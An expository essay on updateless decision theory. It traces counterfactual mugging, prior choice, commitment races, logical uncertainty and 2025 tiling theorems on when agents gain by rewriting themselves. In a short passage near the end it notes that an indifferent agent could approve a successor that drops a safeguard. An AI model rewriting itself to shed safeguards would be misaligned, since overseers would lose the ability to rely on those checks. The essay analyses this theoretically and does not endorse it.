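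For dependence functions that are differentiable but not of this polynomial form, Cooper and colleagues let the imagined simulations vary with the agent's policy. They also give a rule that makes the same policies ratifiable without simulations. If a function is continuous but not differentiable, they can construct only a series of approximate problems, whose best policies converge on best policies for the real one. If the function jumps, none of their methods applies, and they show that in some such problems no reasonable self-locating beliefs would always make the best policy ratifiable. The function would jump, for example, if Omega rewarded only people who were certain to pay and gave nothing to someone who paid with probability 0.999. They also assume that repeated responses to the same policy are independent random draws, and show that they can't drop this assumption.

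Even where the theorem applies, the best policy may not be the only ratifiable one. In one example, the sisters Dorothea and Theodora play a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Dorothea has three ratifiable policies: never cooperate, cooperate with probability about 0.36, and cooperate with probability about 0.88. Of all her policies, cooperating with probability 0.88 is the best and cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst.

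The same difficulty arises in counterfactual mugging if Omega runs two simulations on heads and gives the reward only if both agree to pay. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying with probability x is worth

5,000x² − 50x

dollars. Paying for certain is ratifiable and worth $4,950. But refusing for certain is ratifiable too, because a simulation that expects the other to refuse sees nothing to gain by paying. In the $101 game, the value is 50x² − 50.5x. Paying for certain is again ratifiable, although it loses 50 cents, so the proof doesn't remove the 2009 counterexample.

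Whether a causal decision theorist still wants to rewrite herself therefore depends on which policy she expects to settle on. With one simulation, she foresees that she will pay, so she has nothing to gain by rewriting herself. With two, if she foresees that both will refuse, she would give up almost $4,950 to become someone who pays before Omega copies her. If she will be able to tell that she is real, as in Nesov's problem, the argument from simulation does not apply, and she wants to rewrite herself as before.

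### Caring about a branch that did not occur

Another way to pay after updating is to accept that the coin landed tails and still value what happens to the other version of oneself on heads. Let w be how much the agent values a dollar in that branch compared with a dollar in her own. Paying is then worth

wR − C

where R is the reward and C the price. With Nesov's amounts, she pays if w is above 0.01.

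To agree with an updateless agent whatever the amounts R and C, she needs w to equal q/(1 − q), where q is the prior probability of heads, because paying is the better policy when qR exceeds (1 − q)C. That is 1 for a fair coin and 1/9 for a coin that lands heads one time in ten. Her values therefore have to include the prior probabilities that she dropped from her beliefs when she updated. It's hard to see why someone would care nine times less about a person because a coin was biased against that person's existence, unless she were already judging her choice by the prior.

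She might say that the heads branch is real and that w measures how much of reality it takes up. But Nesov stipulated that the coin lands tails in practically all quantum worlds, which rules out the most familiar version of that reply. Stastny allows that people could care about counterfactual worlds for other reasons, but he finds it nonsensical to care about logically impossible worlds, such as one where a digit of pi is different. Caring about the heads branch also doesn't help an orthodox causal decision theorist, because her payment has no effect in that branch. An evidential decision theorist can treat her payment as evidence of how Omega would have treated her there.

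An agent may care about the other branch only partly, giving it a weight w relative to her own. A reader of a 2014 post by Fallenstein proposed values like these and tested them with a reward of $101 and a price of $100. An updateless agent pays, but anyone who gives the other branch even 2% less weight than her own refuses. Such an agent can still want to rewrite herself. If w is 0.5, she pays only for rewards above $200. If the reward is $150, she foresees that she will refuse, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth $25 to her. She would therefore spend up to $25 to change how she will choose or what she will care about. She stops wanting to rewrite herself only if w matches the prior odds.

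In a post, Fallenstein considered what an *updating* agent would have to care about. A woman wakes in the year 2100, and Omega hands her a button. Omega tells her that either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that she would press the button, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that she would not. In any other case, she would have woken without a button. Pressing it only harms her. The harm is terrible in the original example, but the argument works even if it is small.

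Suppose that both fates were equally likely, humanity's survival has a utility of 1,000,000, pressing the button lowers utility by 1, and Omega is right 99% of the time. Given that she has the button, humanity has almost certainly survived if she presses it and has almost certainly died out if she doesn't.

| Choice | Value after updating on having the button | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|
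| Press | 989,999 | 499,999.5 |
| Don't press | 10,000 | 500,000 |

An agent who updates in this way presses the button, as though she could save humanity by hurting herself. Her choice affects only whether she gets hurt and in which of the cases she receives the button. Beforehand, she would have preferred to be someone who doesn't press it.

Fallenstein then tried to rescue updating by reinterpreting it as a preference. The agent keeps her prior but gives zero value to every outcome in which she isn't there with the button. When her policy can't affect whether she makes an observation, she should then act just as she would if she updated. Here she has the button half the time under either policy, so she should again press it. Fallenstein thought hardly anyone has such values, since they imply not caring at all what happens to humanity in outcomes where one isn't there to make the observation.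 They also make the choice of zero matter, although in standard theory adding the same number to every utility changes no decisions. An agent deciding whether to bring itself into existence would do so only if the resulting world had a value above zero.

The button is a problem mainly for evidential reasoning. A causal decision theorist treats humanity's fate as fixed, so she doesn't press it because pressing can only hurt her. In counterfactual mugging, the coin lands tails half the time whatever the agent's policy, and Fallenstein granted that updating looks sensible there. The button example therefore gives an evidential decision theorist a reason to distrust updating in general, but it doesn't show that someone who has seen tails should care about what would have happened on heads.

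### An update that keeps the value of other branches

In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a different update rule as part of infra-Bayesianism, a theory they designed for agents whose world is too complicated for them to describe exactly. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility across the set. Kosoy explained on the podcast AXRP that updating every distribution in the set separately makes the agent disagree with its earlier plan.

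To prevent this, they give each member of the set two parts, m and b. The part m is like a probability distribution, except that its total can be less than one. After an update, its total records how probable the agent's branch was beforehand. The part b is a number that records the expected utility of the branches that did not occur. If f is the utility that a plan would produce in each possible outcome, the plan's value is

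the minimum over all (m, b) of m(f) + b

where m(f) is the sum of the utilities in f, weighted by m. When the agent observes an event E, she replaces each pair by

(m restricted to E, b + the utility that m expects outside E)

and doesn't rescale the members separately. She then subtracts one constant from all the values of b and divides everything by one number, which can't change which plan is best. To calculate the utility outside E, she needs to know what she would have done there.

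If the set has only one member, b adds the same amount to every option, and the rule gives the same choices as ordinary conditioning. With several members, b can change which of them is the worst case. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, she gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, she gets 0.5 on tails whatever she says, but on heads she gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The best plan is always to say "tails", which guarantees at least 0.5 on average. If the coin lands heads and she updates each environment separately, either answer might get her nothing, so she has no preference. Here b is 0.5 for the first environment and 0.25 for the second, the amounts that her answer on tails contributes to the average. When she includes b, saying "tails" guarantees 0.5 and saying "heads"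 only 0.25, so she keeps to the plan.

For counterfactual mugging, the set contains one environment in which Omega predicted payment and one in which it predicted refusal. The agent assumes that she gets infinite utility if she proves a prediction wrong, which Kosoy and Appel call Nirvana. A perfect predictor is never proved wrong, so this assumption doesn't conflict with anything she observes, but it ensures that a false prediction is never the worst case. After tails, m gives a total weight of 0.5 to her branch in both environments, while b is 5,000 where Omega predicted payment, from the reward on heads, and 0 where it predicted refusal.

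| Choice after tails | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 5,000 − 50 = 4,950 | Infinite | 4,950 |
| Refuse | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

She pays. If she had conditioned each environment separately and dropped b, the worst case would have been −100 for paying and 0 for refusing, so she would have refused.

Kosoy said on AXRP that she first introduced infinite utility as an ad hoc idea. She and Appel later replaced it by representing an impossible event with an empty set of distributions. The minimum over an empty set is infinite, so the calculation gives the same result.

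An agent who updates this way has no reason to rewrite herself before the toss, because she will rank the options after tails the same way she ranks them now. But the rule achieves this by carrying forward the prior weight of her branch and the value of the other branch, the same quantities an updateless agent uses to choose. Someone who thinks the $10,000 stopped mattering when the coin landed tails will see no reason to keep b.

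The theory can't express some problems using separate environments and Nirvana. Kosoy described a condition called *pseudo-causality*, under which an outcome can't depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. In counterfactual mugging, an agent whom Omega has misjudged still has a 50% chance of seeing tails and proving it wrong. In Parfit's hitchhiker with a perfect driver, a traveller whom the driver expects to refuse never reaches the city, so she can't prove him wrong. She gets nothing whether she would pay or not, so the worst case is zero under both policies and she sees no reason to rewrite herself. If the driver sometimes rescues people he expects to refuse, however rarely, an infinite reward restores the preference for paying. With a perfect driver, the theory gives the right answer if she instead assigns outcomes directly to each whole policy, as an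 updateless agent does.

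## 2009 to 2024: what a fixed prior costs

An updateless agent pays Omega because her prior gives heads a probability of one half. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), a LessWrong user asked where that probability comes from. Nesov's story says the coin is fair. An agent outside a story needs another source for her prior, and if she never revises it, she will keep any mistake it contains.

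### Which prior to fix

Suppose the agent's prior treats the coin as fair, but the engineers who made it know that it lands heads only once in a thousand tosses. With Nesov's amounts, a policy of paying has these values:

By her prior: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

By the engineers' probabilities: 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90

She pays, and loses about $90 per toss on average. An updateless agent who started with the engineers' knowledge would refuse. Reading the engineers' report may not stop her from paying. As in the biased-coin example, she can keep paying if Omega rewards her overall tendency to pay across all the reports she might have read.

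The fixed prior could be the one the agent is born with. Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a problem with this choice. A newborn agent needs a broad prior, because she can't learn that she lives in a certain kind of world if she started out giving it zero probability. But a broad prior also gives some weight to very strange worlds. One of Demski's examples is Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to behave like an updating agent everywhere else.

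Let z be the prior probability of Lizard World and L the lizards' reward. If she would otherwise meet Omega on Earth, a policy of paying is worth 4,950(1 − z) dollars and a policy of refusing is worth zL. If z is one half, she refuses Omega whenever the lizards offer more than $4,950. If z is one in a million, they have to offer about $5 billion, but a broad prior doesn't rule that out. The lizards work like No-mega, the predictor that rewards refusers. Demski's example also shows that experience never weakens their influence, because z would stay the same even if the agent lived on Earth for fifty years without seeing a talking lizard.

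She could also use the prior she holds on the day she rewrites herself, as a Son of X does. By then she has learned that she lives on Earth, so the lizards no longer matter. But any false belief she held that day stays in her calculations permanently. Fallenstein recommended something similar to this choice of prior in 2010.

The third candidate is an idealised prior. Demski imagines people who know exactly what an AI should value and only have to choose its prior. If the prior is too broad, the AI will sacrifice their interests to worlds they don't believe in. If it contains too much knowledge, the AI will turn down bargains they would have wanted it to make. The obvious choice is their own prior, but they don't know precisely what that is. Suppose they have narrowed it down to two possibilities, and an AI that gave each an even chance forever would cause what they consider a catastrophe.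 They would want the AI to find out which is right and then use only that one, so on this question they want it to update.

Demski thinks people are in the same position with regard to themselves, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. He calls the prior they are looking for the "correct" one, by which he doesn't mean the most accurate. The most accurate prior for a coin that landed tails gives tails a probability of one, and an agent who used it would never pay Omega. Demski argues that we need some further standard by which one half is the right probability for a fair coin, but he doesn't supply it.

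### Paying every week for the same toss

Demski also imagines Omega coming back every week to ask for another $100 over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted she would pay on tails. By her prior, paying has an expected value of $4,950 each week, just as it did the first time, so an updateless agent who can afford it pays forever. After a hundred weeks she has given away $10,000. Demski expects many people who would gladly pay in the first week to feel foolish by then.

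He considers a requirement he calls Eventual Learning. The agent chooses policies using a prior that lags behind her evidence, but every fact must eventually enter the prior. If facts enter slowly enough, she can learn from experience that Omega is honest, pay on each new coin, and still eventually stop paying for an old one.

This brings back her wish to rewrite herself. Suppose she will take the result into account after 52 weeks. Before the toss, she values each later week's payment at $4,950, so she would like to become someone who never stops paying. Demski imagines a critic objecting that an updateless agent departs from the best play in her own branch only when she has a good reason. He answers that a reason supplied by the prior is only as good as the prior. He also pointed out that nobody had yet proved that updateless agents avoid rewriting themselves, a gap he and two colleagues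 began to fill in 2025. An agent with a broad enough prior might also rewrite herself out of ignorance.

Demski doesn't claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He also sketches an alternative in which the hypotheses in the prior bargain with one another over the policy, so that one that requires too many sacrifices from the others gets only limited influence. But in a single mugging, the heads branch has nothing to offer the tails branch in return for its $100. To justify paying, he has to imagine that the payment is part of a larger bargain, whose details he leaves open.

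### Situations the prior does not contain

A prior can also fail by leaving out a possibility. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant point out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every situation. If the earlier self never conceived of an observation, her policy includes no response to it, and her prior has no probability she could use to work one out.

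In textbook problems, the prior includes every possibility by assumption. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a real agent can't satisfy that assumption, because she is smaller than the world she is part of. A complete model of the world would have to include a complete model of her, which wouldn't fit inside her head. She therefore has to think of new possibilities as she goes along, and her earlier self doesn't know enough to make all her decisions.

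An updating agent has the same limitation, but she has some protection against it when she makes predictions. Suppose one hypothesis in her prior has a weight of 1/1,024. If she scores her predictions by the logarithmic rule from the urn example, her total score will never fall more than 10 points behind that hypothesis's score, even if all her hypotheses are false. This is because she moves weight towards hypotheses that have predicted well. An updateless agent can do the same in cases like the urn, where her predictions affect only her own branch. But the guarantee doesn't cover how well either agent acts, and the known results about good actions assume that the prior included the truth.

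### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), proposed a way for an updateless agent to handle possibilities she hadn't thought of. A *closed-minded* agent keeps to the policy she first chose. This may be impossible, for instance if she learns of a rule that forbids the planned action. An *open-minded* agent works out what her initial prior should have been if she had thought of the new possibility, and follows the policy that is best by this revised prior. She changes which possibilities the prior covers without conditioning it on what she has seen.

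The example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each either swerves or dares, which means driving straight on. The agent is one of the drivers. The other predicts her perfectly and moves first. If he is normal, he swerves when he predicts that she will dare whatever he does, and dares when he predicts that she will swerve in response. If he is crazy, he always dares. The agent gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Let c be the prior probability that he is crazy.

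| Her response if he dares | Against a normal driver | Against a crazy driver | Average if c = 0.05 | Average if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Daring is the better policy if c, the prior probability that the other driver is crazy, is below 0.1. At first the agent has never thought of crazy drivers, so she plans to dare and expects the other driver to swerve. When he dares instead, it occurs to her that he might be crazy. A closed-minded agent sticks to her plan and crashes, while an open-minded agent asks what c should have been at the start and swerves if she decides on one half.

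If she decides using c = 0.05, she still dares. Only a crazy driver would have dared against someone with that policy, so she is about to crash. An updating agent would swerve whatever c had been. An open-minded agent therefore remains updateless about everything she had thought of, or should have thought of, and still accepts large losses in one branch for the sake of another.

Other people can take advantage of an agent's open-mindedness. Suppose c should have been one half, and a normal driver knows that seeing him dare will make her think of crazy drivers. He dares in order to put the idea in her head, and she swerves and gets −1. A closed-minded agent would have scared him off and got 0. Macé and colleagues describe a variant that refuses to reconsider whenever reconsidering would let someone exploit it. They prefer the exploitable version because this agent crashes into the crazy driver,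 and by the revised prior her policy is worth −5 instead of −1.

Their proposal needs a rule for assigning probabilities to a new possibility, and they leave the choice open. One popular suggestion, reverse Bayesianism, is to keep the ratios between the old probabilities the same. They cite philosophers who object that discovering a new possibility can itself be evidence about the old ones. In a comment under Demski's 2024 essay, one of the three added that they had also meant to allow the agent to change her prior because she has found better principles for setting priors.

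An open-minded agent can also want to rewrite herself. Macé and colleagues suggest she might prefer to become closed-minded if following a settled policy takes less computing, or if she expects her future self to adopt beliefs or preferences that she doesn't endorse now. She might also prefer it if other agents find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make her threats and promises more effective.

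### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who had worked on updateless reasoning with Demski, made a more general argument in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He was answering people who expect very advanced AI systems to avoid conflict simply by being updateless. In his view, every piece of information presents an agent with a trade-off. If she lets her actions depend on it, she can respond better to her circumstances, but anyone who can predict her response gains some power over her.

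In Chicken, for example, an agent could watch the other driver and dare only if he swerves. She would never crash, but a driver who knew this would always dare. To avoid being bullied, she could commit to daring before finding out anything about him. Even thinking about what he is likely to do might give her a reason to back down, so she has some incentive to commit before thinking very much. This pressure to commit early is called a commitment race.

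Two updateless agents can both do badly in such a race. With the payoffs above, suppose each thinks there is a 95% chance that the other will back down. Committing to dare then has an expected payoff of −0.5, compared with −1 for giving way to someone who dares, so both commit and both get −10. Each followed the best policy according to her own prior, and nothing she learned later could make her change it.

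Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, other agents can exploit it in the same way. If it doesn't, she is simply being updateless. She could have the benefits of both updating and not updating if she knew in advance exactly which situations each fact would help or harm her in, but she usually doesn't. She therefore still has to choose what to update on, and agents with different priors will choose differently.

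Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents don't refuse to learn and have no reason to fear information. He said that for them, learning means reacting to news as their past selves would have wanted, and that they should never need to stay ignorant unless somebody accepts a loss to punish them for knowing something. Soto agreed that he had caricatured updateless agents by calling them scared. An updateless agent can read anything, but she has to use her prior to decide how her actions will depend on what she reads, and she can decide badly. Yudkowsky's objection corrects Soto's description, but the drivers in the example still crash, because the crash didn't depend on either of them avoiding information.

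Another participant suggested that an agent who meets a bully should sometimes dare back, often enough that the bully wishes he had cooperated. If both drivers have the same payoffs and toss a coin to decide who swerves, each averages −0.5. If the agent dares back with a probability above 5%, the bully averages less than −0.5, so he does better to accept the coin toss. This works if he can predict her response and cares only about the payoffs in the game. Soto answered that the bully might have a different idea of what is fair, and might have committed himself to punishing anyone whose idea is too far from his own.

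A defender of open-minded updatelessness replied that if the agent knows of specific ways open-mindedness could hurt her, her revised prior already takes them into account. If she doesn't know of any, assuming that open-mindedness does more harm than good would be arbitrary. Soto thinks the agent is still relying on whatever prior she now has.

These problems give little reason to prefer updating. An agent who always responds to what others have done avoids crashes by giving way to everyone who commits first, and Soto concedes that such agents might lose most of their resources. One reader concluded, and Soto largely agreed, that the difficulty lies in game theory and that problems with several players can't in general be reduced to problems with one. Soto's argument weakens the claim that updatelessness settles how agents should bargain, but it doesn't affect counterfactual mugging, where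 Omega follows a known rule and isn't competing with the agent.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

One of Soto's readers proposed a simple rule that the agent should update on the results of calculations but not on observations. An agent that follows this rule never has a reason to avoid thinking. But it forgoes the gains from a version of counterfactual mugging that Nesov described in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* in September 2009, a few weeks after Dai proposed his theory.

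Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid had it been even. She doesn't know the digit beforehand and assigns a probability of one half to each result. A policy of paying therefore seems worth $4,950, as it was with the coin. Omega then tells her that the digit is even, which she can check by calculating the digit.

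A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but the digit is a logical fact, settled by calculation alone. If it is even, a world in which it is odd is a contradiction, like a world in which 2 + 2 = 5, so the agent who pays would be giving up $100 for the sake of a branch that was never possible.

Standard probability theory doesn't allow a prior of one half here because, as *Embedded Agency* notes, it gives every logical truth a probability of one. An ideal Bayesian's prior would already give "odd" a probability of zero, so a policy of paying would be worth −$100, and she could be fully updateless and still refuse. To give the same answer as in the coin case, the agent needs a prior that leaves arithmetic uncertain and doesn't change after she has done the calculation.

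It is also unclear what Omega is supposed to predict. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* argued that the problem isn't well defined if she checks the digit. If the digit is really odd, Omega must work out what she would do after verifying that it is even, but a correct verification would show that it is odd. Omega could imagine that her calculation went wrong, but that is a different situation. This difficulty doesn't arise if she doesn't check, because Omega can then predict how she would respond to being told that the digit is even.

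Even so, updating on calculations gives an agent the same reason to rewrite itself as updating on coin flips does. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which came out of a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts from an agent who is too limited to calculate the digit of pi and should agree to pay. Suppose she has to write a more powerful program that will face Omega in her place. Making it pay is in effect a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. She values the bet at $4,950, so she writes a program that pays, even though the digit's parity will be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If the program were going to update on its calculations and refuse, she would want to rewrite it.

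Keeping a fixed prior about mathematics would remove the conflict, but the prior would have to be reasonable. The wiki entry *Counterfactual Mugging* mentions a proposal to use logical inductors for this. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer, so that no easily found series of bets can exploit it. But Demski and colleagues call its "prior" terrible, because its early beliefs can be almost anything. Someone who knows nothing about a coin has a reason to treat heads and tails alike, whereas an early belief about a digit may just be a number that the reasoner hasn't had time to correct. At Nesov's stakes, she would pay forever if her first guess gave "odd" a probability of more than about 1%. She could choose her fixed prior after more thought, but by then she would have settled many of the questions that an earlier self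 would have wanted to bet on.

Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as though she had updated on her calculations whenever that benefits her, as an updateless agent can with the demonstration flips of a biased coin. They say nobody yet knows how to achieve this. One obstacle is that it isn't clear what counts as an observation. A person who thinks for an hour may change many of her beliefs without learning any new fact that she could write down and plan for. They therefore treat the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation, so a policy assigns an action to every set of beliefs she might come to hold.

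At any moment, a logical inductor has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements. A statement that lists all those probabilities is far longer than any statement on the list, so the inductor has no probability for it. Yet an updateless agent needs the probabilities of such statements to compare policies. In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat deals with this by imposing extra rules on beliefs about very long statements, so that changes in belief produced by thinking can again count as ordinary updates.

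The agent would still need sensible beliefs about what would happen if she responded in a certain way to a certain state of belief. Demski and colleagues suggest further rules for extending her beliefs about short statements to long ones. For example, her expectation for the sum of two quantities should equal the sum of her expectations for each, and if she believes something holds for every number, she should believe it of any particular number, however long its description. They conjecture that some version of these rules would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent who is uncertain about mathematics, but haven't proved it.

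## 2025: proofs that updateless agents gain nothing by rewriting themselves

In 2009, Nesov remarked that choosing whole strategies achieves reflective consistency more or less by definition, and he thought the idea rather empty for that reason. The informal argument is that no successor can improve on the policy the agent already ranks highest. But this applies only to an agent that picks all its responses at once.

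When Demski and colleagues finished *Understanding Trust* in March 2025, they knew of no published theorem that made the argument precise. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a call for people to join his research, Demski had mentioned only a limited result, which he credited to a colleague, for agents that use logical induction. He calls such results *tiling* theorems because each version of an agent passes a property on to the next, so the property repeats through time like tiles across a floor.

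In *Understanding Trust*, one decision-maker trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times, or a person and an AI system. The authors suggest that the second case may matter even more than an AI system's trust in its own successors, although their theorems are all about an agent's trust in itself. Trust always depends on which modifications are available.

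### A model of self-modification

The agent makes one of several possible observations and then picks one of the actions available after that observation. Her memories count as part of the observation. A policy is therefore a table that lists one action for each observation.

Some actions are self-modifying, and each of these overwrites a fixed list of rows. For example, the agent might press a button on Monday that changes her response to "tails" on Tuesday from "refuse" to "pay".

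Every self-modifying action also has a look-alike, an action that leaves the table unchanged but that no observer could tell from the real one. Demski and colleagues imagine one robot that alters its own circuits with a soldering iron and another that only pretends to.

A policy's *effective policy* produces the same outward behaviour without any rewriting. It is built by replacing a self-modifying action with its look-alike and writing the responses that action would have forced directly into the table. If one of those responses is itself a self-modifying action, the step is repeated until none are left.

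This procedure has to end and give the same result whatever the order of the replacements. Suppose her action on Monday would overwrite her response on Tuesday, while her action on Tuesday would overwrite her response on Monday. Starting with Monday's action then gives a different table from starting with Tuesday's. Demski and colleagues exclude such problems. They also assume that every rewrite is certain to work and that the rows it changes don't depend on what is already in the table.

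### Theorem 1 and the mugging

The first theorem assumes only *Policy Fairness*, which means that the agent gives two policies the same expected utility if they have the same effective policy. Under this assumption, an agent who follows UDT 1.1, and so chooses her whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification.

To prove it, let π be any policy that includes self-modification and eff(π) its effective policy. There is nothing left to replace in eff(π), so its effective policy is itself:

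eff(eff(π)) = eff(π)

Thus π and eff(π) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness

E(u | my policy is π) = E(u | my policy is eff(π))

For every policy that includes self-modification, there is one without it that is exactly as good.

Suppose the agent finds two buttons the day before Omega tosses its coin. The real button rewrites her so that she will pay on tails, and the dummy does nothing. She can press either button or neither, and Omega predicts what she will actually do on tails.

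| The day before | Response to tails in her table | What she does on tails | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves both alone | Pay | Pays | $4,950 |
| Leaves both alone | Refuse | Refuses | $0 |
| Presses the dummy | Pay | Pays | $4,950 |
| Presses the dummy | Refuse | Refuses | $0 |
| Presses the real button | Pay | Pays | $4,950 |
| Presses the real button | Refuse | Pays | $4,950 |

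The two policies that use the real button have the same effective policy, which is to press the dummy and pay. An agent who follows UDT 1.1 can get $4,950 without rewriting herself, so she gains nothing by using the real button.

An updating agent would refuse on tails without the real button, so she strictly prefers to press it. Omega treats both agents alike, so Policy Fairness holds for her too, and her wish to press the real button comes from how she chooses.

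### What fairness leaves out

Demski and colleagues take the idea of a fair problem from Yudkowsky. An agent's success in a fair problem depends only on how rational she is. It is fair to punish agents for walking east, because they can walk somewhere else, but unfair to punish them for being written in C++ instead of Python.

A predictor is unfair in this sense if it fines everyone who uses updateless decision theory, whatever they do, or if it pays $1,000 to anyone who presses the real button and nothing to anyone who presses the dummy. An updateless agent who expected to meet either predictor might well rewrite herself. Demski and colleagues think every tiling theorem needs some fairness assumption, because otherwise the environment could punish agents for staying as they are.

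Some strange predictors are fair because they respond to what the agent would do. No-mega rewards people who would refuse to pay Omega, and the lizards of Lizard World reward a policy of acting like an updating agent elsewhere. An agent can collect these rewards by choosing a different policy, without changing how she chooses. Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) includes a similar restriction in its definition of a decision problem. Whoever sets the problem may check what an agent's way of choosing would recommend in any number of real or imagined situations but may not read the agent's source code, so two programs that always give the same answers must do equally well.

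Policy Fairness can also fail when nobody objects to how the agent thinks. Suppose Omega reads the response to tails in her table but ignores any later rewriting, and a third button would rewrite her to refuse. If that response is "pay" and she presses the button, Omega gives her $10,000 on heads and she keeps her $100 on tails. That is worth $5,000 on average, $50 more than simply paying, so an updateless agent would strictly prefer to rewrite herself.

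The same problem arises when thinking takes time and energy. Macé, Clifton and Kollin suggested that an agent might want to become closed-minded to save computation, or because other agents would find her easier to simulate. Both advantages depend on how she reaches her decisions, so Policy Fairness excludes them even though neither involves a hostile predictor. Excluding them seems a more serious gap than excluding predictors that punish a decision theory, because every real agent uses time and energy to think.

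The expected utilities in the assumption come from the agent's own prior, so fairness is a condition on what she believes. A very broad prior will probably violate it. Suppose she assigns a probability of one in a million to the existence of a being that pays $1 million for pressing the real button and nothing for pressing the dummy. That possibility adds $1 to the value of rewriting herself. In the table above, an extra $1 would be enough to make her prefer rewriting, while a slight suspicion that the real button might damage her would be enough to make her prefer not to.

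### Indifference, and loyalty to a bad prior

Four policies in the table tie for best, and two of them use the real button. UDT 1.1 doesn't require the agent to pick one of the other two. If the button cost $10, she would strictly prefer not to use it, but when rewriting is free, she can do it without contradicting the theorem.

Her successor would pay on tails because the button had fixed that response, without working out whether paying was best. A more powerful button could overwrite every row with the response that UDT 1.1 would have chosen. The successor would then never compare policies again, and she would still be indifferent to pressing the button. She is therefore reflectively consistent by Theorem 1 but not reflectively stable, because she can also approve a successor that makes its choices by a different method. Someone who wants an AI system to preserve a safeguard would presumably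 want it to prefer keeping the safeguard, and an indifferent agent has no such preference.

Theorem 1 also holds for any prior. An agent who wrongly treats a heavily biased coin as fair can keep losing money to Omega, and her prior gives her no reason to become someone who refuses to pay. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, conjectured that even a highly capable AI system could permanently keep a weakness in its decision-making that causes failures only in unusual situations. A mistaken prior could be such a weakness in an updateless agent, who would see no gain in removing it. Demski accepts in *Coherent Care* that needing someone to supply a prior is a real drawback of updateless decision theory, and one that causal and evidential decision theory avoid because they need only the agent's present beliefs.

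### Trusting a self one cannot predict

Demski and colleagues are not very satisfied with Theorem 1. The agent selects every response in a single calculation, so it never has to rely on a later decision.

They want a theorem that respects the *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which says that an agent should be able to trust a later self by reasoning about how it chooses, without predicting what it will do. People trust experts in a similar way, since a client who could predict all of an expert's decisions would hardly need to hire one. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski explains why an earlier tool called a reflective oracle doesn't help here. It allows Bayesian agents to reason about themselves without contradiction, but only by letting them look ahead to the output of any computation, including their own.

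The principle comes from Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 work on agents that act only after proving that an action meets some standard. Such an agent can't approve a successor by checking each of its future actions, so it needs a general proof that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem rules out such a proof if the agent and its successor use the same proof system. By the theorem, if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S. A system that could prove this for every statement would prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can safely approve successors that use a weaker system, but their successors would need a weaker one still. Stuart Armstrong observed in the same year that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he didn't prove a tiling theorem. In a reply under *Seeking Collaborators*,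 someone who appears to be Demski says he has lost interest in the proof-based approach, because results about probabilities look strong enough and maximising expected value is a better model of how agents act.

### Theorem 2 assumes away the difficulty

UDT 1.0 is a more natural place to look for trust, because it chooses one response at a time and leaves the others open. But an agent who follows it can coordinate badly with herself, so Theorem 2 adds an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. Let π* be the policy she will in fact follow. If another policy π is at least as good as π* overall, then for every observation o

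E(u | my response to o is π(o)) ≥ E(u | my response to o is π*(o))

If the agent judges a policy as a whole to be at least as good as her own, each of its actions must also look at least as good as hers when she judges them one at a time.

Given Policy Fairness and Policy Coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it strictly preferred one after some observation, so that its policy π* contained that action. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy of π* is as good as π* overall. By Policy Coordination, the action that the effective policy assigns to the same observation must look at least as good as the self-modifying one. That action involves no self-modification, so UDT 1.0 could not have strictly preferred to self-modify.

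In the button game, the agent who expects to press red both times violates the assumption. She rates the policy of pressing green twice above her own, yet red looks better to her than green each time she chooses, so she would want to rewrite herself.

Demski and colleagues think the theorem relies on too strong an assumption, Policy Coordination, which they call "bold and unjustifiable". The agent trusts herself only because this assumption makes her believe that her decisions are good, and nothing about how she chooses supports that belief.

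### Theorem 3, assumption by assumption

The third theorem reaches the same conclusion about UDT 1.0 from five different assumptions. It assumes that the agent knows how she will choose, but not that she knows what she will choose.

Under *Limited Self-Modification*, each rewrite changes exactly one row of the table. That row can't be the one that contains the rewriting action, and the response the rewrite forces can't be another rewrite. The real button in the mugging meets these conditions, but becoming a Son of X would not, because it changes the agent's responses to many observations at once.

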